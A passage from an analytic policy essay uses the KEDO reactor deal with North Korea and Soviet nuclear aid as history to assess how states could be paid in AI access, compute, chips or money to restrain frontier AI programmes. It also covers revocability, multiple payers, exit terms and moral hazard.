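The same argument applies to the grid. To connect the reactors, North Korea would have needed loans from international institutions, and American law required Washington to oppose such loans. A nearly finished power station standing idle would have given Washington a reason to change the law. Smaller plants that suited the existing grid would not have created that pressure.

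Lawrence (2018), in *The United States has learned the wrong lessons from previous diplomacy*, concludes that the reactors were meant to be expensive and slow, because the expense made the American commitment believable. They are usually described as a "carrot", but a good carrot is cheap for the giver and quickly useful to the receiver. Lawrence adds that if the reactors were only a bribe, it is hard to see why North Korea cared who paid for them.

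Lawrence's best evidence is that North Korea wanted the United States itself to provide and finance the reactors. The Clinton administration knew that Congress would never pay for them all, so it proposed the consortium that became KEDO. North Korea then insisted that the consortium have an "American face". In March 1995 its foreign ministry called a reference to a South Korean reactor model in KEDO's charter a declaration that Washington would break the agreement. The two sides finally agreed to describe the reactors as an advanced version of a design of American origin, without mentioning South Korea. Many observers attributed the quarrel to national pride. Lawrence thinks North Korea feared that reactors paid for by Seoul would become an investment in reunification under South Korean rule, while the United States, having spent little, would be free to lose interest.

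The documents and interviews support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Lawrence found no sign of bargaining over fossil-fuel plants in 178 American documents from June 1993 to October 1994. However, a history co-written by the chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, mentions one brief attempt in August 1994 to interest the North Koreans in non-nuclear options. American analysts reported in July 1993 that officials in Pyongyang were arguing over the technical dependence the reactors would bring, so the leadership knew it was asking for that dependence too. Gallucci told Lawrence in 2018 that the North Koreans wanted the United States "hardwired in". In 2006 North Korea's foreign ministry called the reactors "a physical guarantee of confidence building" and did not mention electricity.

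### Prestige, bargaining and other explanations

A simpler explanation for the choice of reactors is that North Korea had long wanted one. Its requests to the Soviet Union went back to 1967, long before it had a bargain with Washington to protect, and by 1985 it wanted a nuclear power station partly to offset South Korea's. Hayes, writing while the talks were under way, also thought that North Korea wanted to match the technological standing of South Korea and Japan. These motives explain the preference for nuclear power better than Lawrence's theory does, but they don't explain why North Korea risked the project over who would build it.

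North Korea's position on that question was also less consistent than Lawrence suggests. At the July 1993 talks in Geneva, the North Koreans seemed content with Russian reactors as long as somebody else paid. In October, Kim Yong Sun, a senior party official, told Hayes that his country did not care whether the technology was American, Russian or South Korean. Kim did insist that the arrangement be an agreement with the United States, because Washington would then have to remove its legal barriers to trade, aid and investment. This supports Lawrence's view that North Korea wanted a new relationship, but suggests that in 1993 it expected to get one from an American signature and changes to American law. North Korea began to insist on American money and an American design only later, or at least insisted more firmly once South Korea was to be the main supplier.

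North Korea froze its reactors in 1994 and left two of them to decay, which was a lot to give up if its proposal to switch reactors was only a stalling tactic. Some American officials in Geneva had suspected a bargaining tactic. They thought North Korea could safely propose the switch because the obstacles were too great for anyone to take up the offer. Hayes had expected North Korea to insist instead on keeping its own programme running under safeguards until the new reactor arrived.

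Dependence could also give the United States leverage. Mitchell Reiss, who negotiated for KEDO, described the reactors to Lawrence as North Korea's "shiny new toy", but he also saw an advantage in being so closely involved in the country's fundamental decisions. He declined to call the project a Trojan horse only because the North Koreans had thought of it. Gary Samore, another negotiator, said that when pressed on why they wanted reactors, the North Koreans answered roughly that Kim Il Sung had said so. Lawrence points out that both men joined the talks after the choice had been made. Gallucci and the others were also speaking more than twenty years afterwards, and had an interest in remembering the project as more than a bribe.

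The mutual tie that Lawrence describes would also have been very uneven. Losing two large reactors could have crippled the North Korean economy, and Lawrence counts that threat as a benefit of the plan. The suppliers would have lost repayments and much prestige. Nearly 2 billion dollars in sunk costs did not stop KEDO's members from abandoning the project. Lawrence replies that the United States had paid almost none of that money. That may be right, but if the bargain failed because American spending was missing, the Korean case cannot show that such spending would have held it together.

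North Korea could have wanted reactors for their prestige and American involvement for its security, so Lawrence goes too far in claiming that the two readings cannot be combined. The evidence for the security motive is good, especially from 1994 onwards. It shows that dependence on a supplier need not deter a recipient, provided that the supplier would also suffer if the arrangement failed.

### Whether civilian nuclear aid spreads the bomb

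The other danger is that the recipient uses the benefit to build what it has promised to forgo. A light-water reactor carries some of this risk. Von Hippel and Hayes calculated that the two KEDO reactors would produce about 400 kilograms of plutonium a year, more than the 300 or so that Hecker expected from North Korea's two unfinished graphite reactors. The plutonium would have been poorer bomb material, contained in fuel that inspectors could count, and North Korea was supposed to dismantle its reprocessing plant. Even so, Hayes considered the new reactors only marginally safer on technical grounds. Most of the improvement came from the need for imported fuel and the ease of spotting a diversion.

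The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined the wider record in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using a new data set of more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000 in which one country promised another civilian nuclear technology, materials or know-how. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. His *Atomic Assistance* adds case histories that include American aid to Iran between 1957 and 1979, Soviet aid to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq. In each case the supplier used nuclear aid as a tool of foreign policy and expected to gain influence without endangering itself.

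The main difficulty is that suppliers do not choose recipients at random. In separate work on the same agreements, Fuhrmann finds that suppliers favour allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democratic suppliers also favour other democracies. A country with a powerful enemy may therefore attract more aid and also have more reason to want a bomb. A government already interested in weapons may seek civilian help as cover. The stronger link among threatened states is as consistent with either possibility as with the idea that aid creates temptation. The risk from any single agreement is also small, since only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons.

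The earlier, more modest aid to North Korea still offers some support for Fuhrmann. Besides the Soviet research reactor, North Korea received help from the IAEA and the United Nations Development Programme, especially with prospecting for uranium, according to Hayes. This helped North Korea become more self-sufficient, because uranium it could mine itself let it fuel graphite reactors without a foreign supplier. A power reactor, though a larger and more alarming benefit than prospecting, would have made it more dependent.

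Some suppliers now try to remove the dangerous part of the benefit in advance. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* discusses American cooperation agreements with the United Arab Emirates, concluded in 2009, and later with Taiwan. Both required the partner to give up making nuclear fuel, so it can have reactors but has to keep buying fuel for them.

### Which AI payments a payer can take back

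Someone designing an AI payment has to consider how easily the payer could stop it and how much it would help a recipient that was cheating. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen notes that money is hard to revoke while hosted access is easy to revoke, and that an easily revoked benefit requires more trust from the recipient. Dennis and colleagues discuss the risk of misuse for each kind of benefit. Neither work ranks the options, so the order below, from safest to riskiest for the payer, draws on their points and on the gaps in an AI freeze.

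| Payment | If the payer stops | What the recipient keeps | Use in a forbidden AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model access | Service ends at once | Answers already received | Limited; it can train a weaker model on the answers |
| Electricity | Imports end at once; a local power station runs while it has fuel | The power station and grid | Indirect; it still needs chips |
| Money | Later instalments end | Everything already paid | Indirect; it can buy chips if someone will sell them |
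| Remote compute | Access ends at once | Any model it has trained and downloaded | Large, unless the provider blocks training |
| Chips on national soil | Repairs and replacements end | The chips | Large |
| Model weights | Nothing is left to withdraw | The model, permanently | Immediate |

Hosted access comes first partly because the payer can adjust it without ending it. The payer can filter dangerous requests, slow the model down, limit how many copies run at once, or offer a narrow model for medicine or farming. A recipient that had the weights could undo most of these restrictions. Dennis and colleagues warn that once a capability has spread in this way, nobody can practically recall it.

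Electricity is mostly harmless, but data centres need a great deal of it. The two KEDO reactors would have produced 2 gigawatts, two fifths of the power that Belfield expects the largest training run of 2030 to need. Electricity is therefore a safe payment for a state that cannot get chips, but a much less safe one for a Gulf monarchy that can. Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients may prefer money to goods of equal value because they can spend it on anything, but a payer might hesitate to give it for the same reason.

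Remote compute is the hardest benefit to place in the table. A payer can cut it off in seconds, but by then the recipient may have finished training a model and downloaded the weights. Some cloud providers rent out what is in effect bare hardware, on which a skilled customer can develop a new kind of model, while others supply ready-made tools that allow much less. Providers could also classify customers' workloads to detect large training runs, and Justen suggests offering compute only for running existing models. With those limits, remote compute would belong near the top of the table. Governments can also impose controls later, as the United States did in November 2026 with a rule on chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

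Chips on national soil might be safer if manufacturers built in controls that blocked certain kinds of AI training, but Dennis and colleagues say this needs substantial further research. O'Keefe includes training people among the benefits for poorer members. This benefit does not appear in the table but resembles the help with uranium prospecting. It is cheap and popular, and the payer cannot take the knowledge back.

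So far this is the payer's ranking. One would expect a recipient to reverse it and prefer what it can keep, but AI equipment ages so fast that this is not always true. Suppose that a benefit is worth *b* in its first year, and take the earlier yearly factors for discounting (*d*), the survival of the promise (*s*) and obsolescence (*r*). If hosted access keeps pace with the frontier, it is worth

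*b* / (1 − *ds*),

while an asset that the recipient owns is worth

*b* / (1 − *dr*).

Access is therefore worth more whenever *s* is greater than *r*. With *d* and *s* both at 0.9 and *b* at 100, access is worth about 530. A reactor that kept its full value would be worth 1,000, so in this simple model a recipient should always prefer owning one to having access. Chips that lost 30 per cent of their value each year would be worth about 270.

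The calculation overstates the case for access because it counts the loss of the service as the only harm from a withdrawal. Dennis and colleagues describe how a state that comes to rely on foreign AI for its economy and public services could be threatened with losing it unless it adopts some unrelated policy. They also suggest that a leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction as a benefit. A recipient could protect itself by keeping older software working or by using two suppliers, but either precaution would also reduce the payer's leverage if the recipient cheated.

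### What access is worth when similar models are free

A payer can charge a high price in restraint only for something the recipient cannot get elsewhere. Dennis and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that most of the world could already use freely downloadable models near the frontier. Suppose that the best of these is three months behind the best closed model on public offer. At the doubling rate assumed earlier, the closed model can then handle tasks about

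2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8

times as long. That would be a real advantage, but a modest one to offer a government in exchange for its own frontier programme. On the same assumption, a promise of a model six months behind the frontier would be worth less than a free download.

Hosted access still has value when a recipient can download a model. A large model needs expensive chips to run, and a country without them gains from a service that includes the computing. Part of what the payer provides is then compute, whatever the agreement calls it. A payer could also offer a model that its companies had not released to the public, or security support that does not come with a download. If developers stopped publishing their weights, promised access would quickly become more valuable, and recipients would have fewer alternatives if the payer cut them off.

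### Payments that would bind both sides

Hosted access makes the recipient depend on the payer but gives the payer little reason to keep providing it. If the service ends, the payer's company loses at most a customer. The reactors Lawrence describes were supposed to give the payer a stronger reason to continue, and two other plans for North Korea might have done so more directly.

Von Hippel and Hayes suggested selling the reactors' electricity to South Korea, at least at first. A converter station near the border would have cost about $125 million per gigawatt. South Korea would then have relied on a plant in the North, which would have relied on South Korean payments. In 2018 South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, proposed rail lines through North Korea to connect the South to the rest of Asia, at an estimated cost of $35 billion. North Korea could have closed the lines, but it would have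 lost its own income from the traffic. International sanctions prevented construction.

The nearest AI equivalent is a data centre on the recipient's territory that also serves the payer's customers. The host could cut the power, and the payer could stop sending replacement chips, but either step would deprive both of something they use every day. However, this arrangement places chips on the recipient's territory, which is near the bottom of the table, and a host that seized them could train a model. A payer that wants this mutual dependence therefore has to accept more risk of misuse. Belfield's partnership avoids that risk by keeping its training sites in the United States, but the allied governments then have no data centre they could switch off.

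Dennis and colleagues mention compute that several states own together, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN. Neither side could easily seize a shared cluster in a third country, and each would lose its investment if the agreement collapsed. Both sides would need to trust the host country.

A swap could reduce the danger further, because the recipient would hand over what worried the payer. In 2009 American and IAEA officials proposed that Iran send abroad 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment, and get it back as fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Similarly, a state could surrender its AI chips and receive the same amount of computing from a jointly owned cluster. The uranium swap failed because the United States wanted all the uranium in one shipment, while Iran wanted to send it in three and receive reactor fuel at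 the same time. A government asked to ship out its chips would probably make the same demand.

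## When the payer collapses or changes its mind

A state that ships out its chips before it gets anything back depends on the payer still being able and willing to deliver months or years later. The payer may run out of money, cease to exist, or come to value another partner more. A new government may take office and dislike what the old one promised. North Korea faced all of these problems between 1990 and 2006, though its own conduct also gave both payers grounds for complaint.

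### Moscow's better offer

The Soviet Union's bargain with North Korea was in trouble well before the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted trade and investment from South Korea. He and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had repeatedly promised Kim Il Sung that economic ties with the South would not lead to political relations. But in June 1990 Gorbachev met the South Korean president, Roh Tae-woo, in San Francisco, and the Soviet Union later recognized South Korea.

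Shevardnadze flew to Pyongyang that September to save what he could, but Kim refused to receive him. According to Radchenko, who draws on the memoirs of the last Soviet ambassador there, Foreign Minister Kim Yong-nam angrily told Shevardnadze that Moscow had broken its commitments under their 1961 alliance treaty. The minister said North Korea would now focus on getting a nuclear deterrent and would leave the NPT. The reactor at Yongbyon had already been running for more than four years, so the weapons effort began before this threat. But the threat shows that North Korea saw its restraint as part of its wider relationship with Moscow, and the Soviet Union could damage that relationship without cancelling the power station.

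South Korea extended about 3 billion dollars in credit to the Soviet Union, while North Korea's unpaid debt to Moscow was approaching 3 billion roubles. When the Soviet Union fell apart, South Korea suspended the credit, and the new Russian government wanted it resumed. In November 1991 Georgii Kunadze, the Russian deputy foreign minister, advised the chairman of the Russian parliament to declare during a visit to Seoul that Russia was ready to end military and nuclear cooperation with the North if it did not accept inspections immediately. The chairman did so. By March 1992 South Korea had agreed to release the credit, with Russia inheriting three quarters of what remained.

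In September 1991 Kunadze had warned the North Korean ambassador that oil supplies were at risk, as well as the power station and military cooperation. Radchenko describes this policy as all stick and no carrot. Russia also had a legitimate complaint, because North Korea's safeguards agreement was more than four years overdue.

In April 1993, a month after North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, President Boris Yeltsin suspended nuclear cooperation with it. The order covered training, exchanges of specialists, nuclear fuel and work on the power station. More than seven years after the agreement, that work had not gone beyond the search for a site, and North Korea owed $1.75 million for the search. The foreign ministry calculated that Russia would also lose $185,000 in fuel sales and $15,000 for servicing a particle accelerator.

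The Soviet collapse did not by itself end the reactor project. Russia took over the commitment, formally kept it for more than a year, and dropped it after a North Korean breach. By then Russia had a better partner and little money, and it had almost nothing to lose by stopping.

### The influence that Russia gave up

The foreign ministry's list of losses left out political influence, which Radchenko considers the most serious loss. North Korea expressed mild regret at the suspension. Two months later, after talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal from the NPT. Russia played practically no part in the negotiations that produced the Agreed Framework.

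Kunadze defended the policy in messages to Radchenko in 2014 and 2015, arguing that North Korea could not pay for Russian goods, that Russia could no longer supply them on credit, and that the North Koreans refused even to discuss their debts. Radchenko accepts that trade was bound to shrink, but argues that ending the political dialogue was a choice. In February 1992 Russia's leading institute on Asian policy had recommended letting North Korea repay its debts in goods, and suggested that Yeltsin stop in Pyongyang on his way to Seoul. Yeltsin went only to Seoul, where he talked of dropping Russia's duty to defend the North.

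Radchenko is right that a visit would have required little of Russia, but it is less clear how much influence Russia had to lose. Soviet military aid to North Korea rose from 321 million roubles in 1981–85 to 1,613 million in 1986–90, yet in those later years North Korea missed every deadline for admitting inspectors. A payer that leaves gives up its chance to influence the recipient, but the Soviet Union got little in return for its aid even while it was paying.

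### An American promise without Congress

The US government was divided over the Agreed Framework from the start. Because the agreement was not legally binding, President Clinton could conclude it without a vote in Congress. According to GAO, the State Department cited the preamble as evidence that the agreement was deliberately nonbinding, because it uses "decided" where a binding text would normally use "agreed." The document also has no procedure for making amendments or settling disputes. GAO warned that such agreements can pressure Congress to pay for a policy it had little part in making.

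Soon after the signing, Republicans won control of both houses of Congress. They did not support the agreement, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. Clinton's administration reassured Congress by keeping the American share small. South Korea was to pay about 70 per cent of the reactors' expected cost of 4.6 billion dollars, and Japan about 1 billion dollars. Martin puts the American share at roughly 1 per cent of the expected total, mainly for fuel oil, KEDO's administration and packing the spent fuel. Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress in 1995 that he expected to need 20 to 30 million dollars a year, assuming other countries would pay for the rest of the oil.

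Other countries paid much less than he hoped. In the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998), the record of a hearing that July, Rust Deming of the State Department admitted that the estimate had been too optimistic. Twenty-two countries and the European Union had given 52 million dollars for oil, and the United States about 120 million. With three months left in the delivery year, KEDO had shipped 152,000 of the 500,000 tonnes due. It was also 47 million dollars in debt according to the subcommittee's chairman, Craig Thomas, or 38 million according to Deming. Even the larger sum was only about 1 per cent of the reactors' price.

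Martin blames Congress for much of the trouble, because it used its control of spending to delay the oil from 1994 onwards. Some of that delay came from disputes unrelated to Korea, such as the budget fight that shut down parts of the American government. Thomas, a Republican who supported the agreement, replied that as far as he knew Congress had given the president all the money he had requested for oil. Both accounts could be true if the administration had requested too little. Thomas gave that as one possible explanation for the debt, and the other was that foreign governments had not paid what was expected of them.

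North Korea responded to the shortfall in the spring of 1998 by starting maintenance work on its closed reprocessing plant and warning of "unpredictably serious" consequences if the United States kept making empty promises. That August it fired a long-range missile over Japan. Japan suspended its contribution to the reactors, and Congress cut the next 35 million dollars for oil. The defence secretary, William Cohen, warned that if America failed to pay, North Korea could call it a breach and be producing plutonium again within weeks (quoted in Cirincione and Wolfsthal, 1998, *Breach of Contract in Korea*).

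Both payers relented in October, but Congress attached new conditions. These included progress in talks between the two Koreas and limits on North Korea's missiles, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*. The Agreed Framework required North Korea to talk to the South but did not mention missiles. Martin considers this habit of tying the nuclear deal to other disputes a major reason for the deal's decline. A payer can change a bargain without renouncing it by continuing to pay but asking for more each time.

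### How the payers stopped

When George W. Bush became president in January 2001, staff at KEDO sensed trouble immediately, a former insider recalls in 38 North's *KEDO* (2021). The following month, North Korea threatened to abandon the agreement if Bush departed from Clinton's policy. The US government replied that it would keep its commitments as long as North Korea did. In March, Republican leaders in Congress urged Bush to replace the reactors with coal-fired power stations. Even so, oil deliveries and work on the site continued for almost two years.

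The change of government mattered most after October 2002, when the United States announced that North Korea had acknowledged a secret enrichment programme. On 11 November Japan and South Korea confirmed that they wanted the reactor project to continue. Three days later KEDO's board, on which the European Union also sat, condemned the enrichment programme as a serious violation and halted oil shipments starting in December. In a December statement reported by NTI, North Korea said the decision left it no choice but to restart its nuclear plants to generate electricity.

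The payers then argued about the reactors for three years. PBS (2003) reported that Washington wanted to end the project permanently and saw "no future" for it, while South Korea, which had invested $1 billion, was reluctant to stop. They compromised by suspending the project for one year, then for another. In September 2005 the American negotiator Christopher Hill announced that the United States supported closing KEDO by the end of the year. 38 North describes the shock at KEDO's New York headquarters, which had received no warning and still had workers in North Korea. The last workers left in January 2006.

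NTI reports that the project had cost $1.56 billion, of which South Korea had paid $1.13 billion. Lawrence puts the total cost at nearly $2 billion. North Korea kept construction equipment worth about $44.5 million, and KEDO demanded compensation for its losses.

### The dispute over blame

KEDO says it ended the project because North Korea persistently failed to take the steps in the 1995 supply agreement. Those steps included staying in the NPT, keeping its graphite reactors frozen and cooperating with inspectors. North Korea had abandoned all three by early 2003. It had also begun buying enrichment equipment in the 1990s, before Bush was president.

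North Korea's case is that the other side fell short before 2002 and then acted first that year. The oil had often been late, the reactors were years behind, and the United States had lifted only some of its sanctions. When KEDO stopped the oil, inspectors were still at Yongbyon and the plutonium freeze was still in force. The insider account in 38 North also blames Washington, but for a different reason. It says KEDO was working, despite its problems, until the Bush administration "pushed it off a cliff".

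The law does not clearly settle the matter. Boehm's *Decennial Déjà Vu*, written before KEDO formally terminated the project, points out that the supply agreement had no clause on suspension or withdrawal. The agreement made the two sides' duties "mutually conditional", so KEDO could stop work because North Korea had broken its promises. But North Korea could equally say that KEDO's delays released it from its own duties. In a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice ruled that a party that helps cause another's breach may not use that breach to end their treaty.

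Boehm doubts that this ruling would help North Korea, because the two sides had never formally agreed a delivery schedule and slow construction did not prevent North Korea from staying in the NPT. But he criticises the United States for never giving a coherent legal reason for stopping. KEDO suspended construction without following the usual procedure in treaty law, which starts with formal notice and three months for the other side to object. Boehm recommends "discontinued performance", in which KEDO would stop delivering until North Korea complied but leave the agreement in place.

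Boehm also cites a 2005 *Washington Post* report that Clinton administration officials had privately said they agreed to the reactors only because they expected the North Korean government to collapse first. If so, the payer's good faith was doubtful even under the president who made the commitment. But the remarks were anonymous and made after the deal had failed, when officials had a reason to sound less trusting than they had been.

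Much of the disagreement is about whether the payers could still have repaired the bargain in late 2002. 38 North argues that a nearly finished reactor would have forced Kim Jong Il to choose between electricity and a weapon he had not yet tested, but admits that nobody can know whether this would have stopped him. The Bush administration believed that paying a government caught cheating would only lead to more cheating.

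KEDO's board stopped the oil shipments that North Korea had been receiving in return for freezing its plutonium programme. It did so over a uranium programme that was probably still years from producing bomb material. Within months North Korea had restarted the plutonium reactor. It might have done so anyway, but losing the oil gave it one less reason to wait.

### When the payer supplies AI

American rules on AI chips have changed much faster than American policy on the reactors. In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups according to how freely they could buy advanced chips. In May, just before companies had to comply, Donald Trump's administration announced that it would scrap the rule. In April it had also begun requiring a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy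 earlier controls, but by July it was promising to grant the licences.

The terms for using chips remotely can also change. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), describes a rule that took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule shows how quickly access terms can change, although it did not break a bargain, because Washington had not promised those companies access in return for restraint. An "interim final rule" can take effect before the government has considered public comments, so it is much quicker than a new law.

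A recipient would therefore want to know which part of the American government was making the promise. A president can easily offer an export licence for chips because Congress usually doesn't have to vote on it, but the next president can withdraw it just as easily. Congress would have to approve any money, probably every year, as it did for the oil for North Korea. A package of chips and money could fail if either the president or Congress stopped supporting it.

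Private companies own the models that a government might promise, and they can raise prices, withdraw an old model, merge or go bankrupt. They can also change who may use their services. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from places where it does not sell its models, such as China, wherever those companies operated. If computing power is scarce, a company is also likely to prefer a bank that pays the full rate over a foreign health ministry paying a fixed, subsidised price.

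The paying government could reduce these risks by buying the service itself and promising to find a replacement if the company fails or refuses. It could also require the company to deposit a copy of the model with an independent operator. If the company went bankrupt, the operator would run the model for the recipient without handing over the weights. This would do little, however, if a new government ordered the operator to stop.

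### Why several payers did not save KEDO

An obvious precaution is to have more than one payer, so that the benefit continues if one leaves. Whether this works depends on how the payers share the job. Suppose that there are three, and each has a 90 per cent chance of still supporting the bargain a year from now, independently of the others. If any one of them can carry on alone, the chance that the benefit continues is

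1 − 0.1³ = 99.9 per cent.

If all three have to continue, it is

0.9³ ≈ 73 per cent,

which is worse than relying on a single payer.

KEDO was much closer to the second arrangement. "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement on the Establishment of the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization* (1995), the organisation's charter, required the United States, Japan and South Korea to reach consensus on every board decision. Although South Korea was paying most of the bill, it could not restart construction without Washington's consent. The United States also had a second veto, because an American company supplied a major reactor component and GAO expected that exporting it would require a formal nuclear agreement between the United States and North Korea.

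An AI consortium could easily repeat this pattern. Japan, the European Union and the Gulf states might pay for a recipient's data centre, but the chips would probably still need American export licences. To act independently, the payers would need a second source of the technology, or American licences granted in advance for the whole period. They would also need a rule that lets the willing payers continue when another leaves.

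In July 2005 South Korea tried to step in by offering to supply as much electricity as the two reactors would have produced, provided the North gave up its nuclear weapons. By then North Korea had announced that it was nuclear-armed, so the payment had to buy much more than a freeze. A substitute payer should therefore be ready before the first one leaves.

### Money in advance and treaty status

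Money paid in advance would have solved the oil problem of 1998. The debt was small, and a reserve covering a year or two of deliveries would have kept a budget dispute in Washington from delaying tankers. KEDO's charter allowed members to contribute through escrow, but it made all contributions voluntary and subject to each member's national budget. If KEDO dissolved, any money left after its debts went back to the members.

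Even a reserve held in escrow would not have preserved the whole bargain in 2002. The parties were disputing whether North Korea deserved to be paid, and a payer that believes it has caught the recipient cheating will try hard to freeze the money. Advance payment protects the recipient against the payer's bankruptcy and ordinary budget delays, but it protects against a payer that has changed its mind only if a third party decides who broke the agreement.

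Treaty status would have given Congress a say at the start and made it harder for a new president to treat the promise as Clinton's private policy. But a treaty would have needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and with the Republicans about to take control, Clinton might well have got no agreement. Ratification would not have secured the money for the oil either, since Congress still has to vote for spending. The supply agreement was binding on KEDO under international law, yet North Korea found no court in which to enforce it, and under KEDO's charter no member was liable for the organization's obligations.

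For AI, making a promise binding seems more useful when the promise is only to allow something, such as the purchase of chips. Congress could write a recipient's access into law, and a later president would then need Congress's help to remove it. A promise of yearly spending would still depend on the annual budget.

### Terms for leaving

Any member could leave KEDO on 90 days' notice, but the supply agreement with North Korea did not say what should happen to the site, the equipment or the freeze if the project stopped, which left the two sides to quarrel over all three. Twenty years after the termination, KEDO says it exists only to settle the remaining obligations.

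Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a treaty that caps the computing power used for training. None of the earlier arms and environmental treaties Finke surveys lists particular conditions under which the whole treaty ends. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the cap. A member could still withdraw during this period in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice.

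The four months are based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and are much shorter than the twelve months in the draft by Scher and colleagues. They are meant to give members time to respond if a country outside the treaty starts to catch up.

Finke does not discuss payment, but in a paid bargain the notice period should reflect how long the recipient needs to replace what the payer supplied. A ministry that uses a hosted model might find another supplier in a few months. A state that surrendered its chips would have to buy new ones and build a data center to house them. Finke cites twelve months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site, so four months' notice would leave that state without computing power for most of a year. A payer that wanted to leave sooner could return equivalent chips or keep providing remote access until the twelve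 months had passed.

A fixed term also has some appeal for a payer whose government changes. The reactor schedule ran from 1994 to 2003, across two presidential elections. An AI bargain could instead run for three years, with all its benefits due before the next election, so that the government that signed it would have to carry it out. The recipient would know that nothing was certain beyond that date. Finke warns that AI developers would spend the last months of a fixed term preparing to resume, so inspectors would have to watch most closely when the payments were about to end.

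The agreement should also say which benefit stops for which breach. If inspectors found an undeclared data centre, the payer might suspend new chip deliveries but keep making the monthly payments for the halt at the declared sites while it lasted. KEDO could have done something similar in 2002 by withholding the reactors and continuing the oil deliveries. The Bush administration would probably have found that hard to defend in Congress, which is a reason to write the rule down before anyone cheats.

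## Whether payment rewards threats

Many of the Agreed Framework's critics in Congress saw the oil and reactors as ransom. They worried about moral hazard, the risk that paying an actor to stop a bad act gives that actor or others a reason to threaten one later.

The objection is that the United States should have refused to pay North Korea to stop building a nuclear threat, because paying creates more threats than it removes. On this view, North Korea kept the means to start again, so it could come back for more, and other governments learned that a weapons programme brings in aid.

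Martin reports that Victor Gilinsky, a former regulator, thought the worst feature of the deal was that it "left the United States subject to continued blackmail". Senator Kit Bond and others warned that the deal could encourage imitators.

Most of the events in this argument happened. The conclusion also requires that North Korea gained more from its threats than it lost, and that other governments noticed, but the evidence for both is weaker.

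### Why North Korea had something to sell

North Korea began building its own graphite reactor in about 1979, when nobody was offering to pay it to stop, so hope of an American payment cannot have been the original motive. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, lists seven states that used nuclear programmes to extract concessions, and thinks governments rarely acquire the technology just to have something to trade. Once they have it, though, they can easily use it to threaten others.

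North Korea was certainly bargaining by September 1991, when its ambassador in Moscow discussed the overdue safeguards agreement with Georgii Kunadze. Radchenko takes the conversation as a good example of North Korea's tactic of selling its compliance "at as high a price as possible". Kim Il Sung wanted direct talks with the United States and progress on his proposals to South Korea, but he controlled only whether to admit inspectors. This supports the critics, because North Korea was seeking concessions for something the NPT already required it to do.

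Radchenko is more sympathetic and sees Kim's approach as ordinary give and take. The ambassador promised his government would consider signing if the international pressure stopped. North Korea signed in January 1992, after the United States had announced the withdrawal of its nuclear weapons from South Korea and the South had cancelled that year's Team Spirit exercise. Radchenko suspects that these concessions did more than Russia's threats, which may even have hardened Kim's position. The timing doesn't show which mattered more, because the threats and the concessions came within a few months of each other.

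### What the threats earned

Szalontai and Radchenko found that North Korea's threats in the 1970s made the Soviet Union less willing to supply a reactor. By the time it changed its mind in 1984, North Korean diplomats had been courteous for several years.

A threat to develop a weapon works best on the government that fears the weapon most. North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal from the NPT led Russia to end nuclear cooperation with it but led the United States to open talks. Russia had little at stake in its relationship with North Korea by then, whereas Martin describes the American government as nearly obsessed with the prospect of a North Korean bomb.

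What North Korea gained from smaller threats is harder to measure. In 1998 American intelligence agencies reported suspicious underground construction at Kumchangri, near Yongbyon, and Washington asked to look inside. The United States delivered a large shipment of food just before the first inspection in May 1999, and the inspectors found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Martin believes the Clinton administration used food as an incentive, although the administration denied it. By 1999 the United States had given more than $100 million in food, compared with about $80 million for fuel oil.

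If the food was payment for the visit, North Korea had sold access to an empty tunnel. But the country was suffering a famine that, by the highest estimates, killed two million people in 1997 and 1998, so the United States would probably have sent much of the food anyway.

Other provocations clearly did North Korea some harm. After it fired a missile over Japan in August 1998, Japan suspended its food aid and its work on the reactors. Martin concludes that such behaviour often won short-term concessions but delayed the larger bargain and strengthened its opponents.

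The critics' strongest example is the 2007 deal. North Korea had tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Four months later, in talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, it agreed to shut down Yongbyon and eventually disable it in return for 50,000 tons of fuel oil at once and up to a million tons later. On the day the agreement was announced, Klingner (2007) argued in *North Korea Nuclear Weapons Agreement Falls Short*, written for the Heritage Foundation, that the deal rewarded bad behaviour and sent a dangerous signal to Iran and other states that wanted the bomb. He also pointed out that it did not directly mention the uranium programme over which the earlier bargain had collapsed.

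The sequence does look like a successful threat, but the payment was much smaller than in 1994, so payments did not simply rise with each new threat. A million tons of oil was about two years of deliveries at KEDO's full rate, and the new agreement promised no reactors, which Klingner found puzzling. The agreement also left the removal of North Korea's existing weapons to later talks, so the other governments were paying less for a smaller concession.

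### Keeping the means to resume

North Korea kept the means to resume its nuclear program, and in 1998 it used them to put pressure on the United States. According to Martin, when oil was late, it temporarily stopped packing its spent fuel and resumed maintenance on its closed reactors. KEDO had already promised that oil, whereas at Kumchangri North Korea wanted extra payment for allowing an inspection. A payer can prevent threats over late deliveries by delivering on time, but it can stop demands for extra payment only by refusing some of them.

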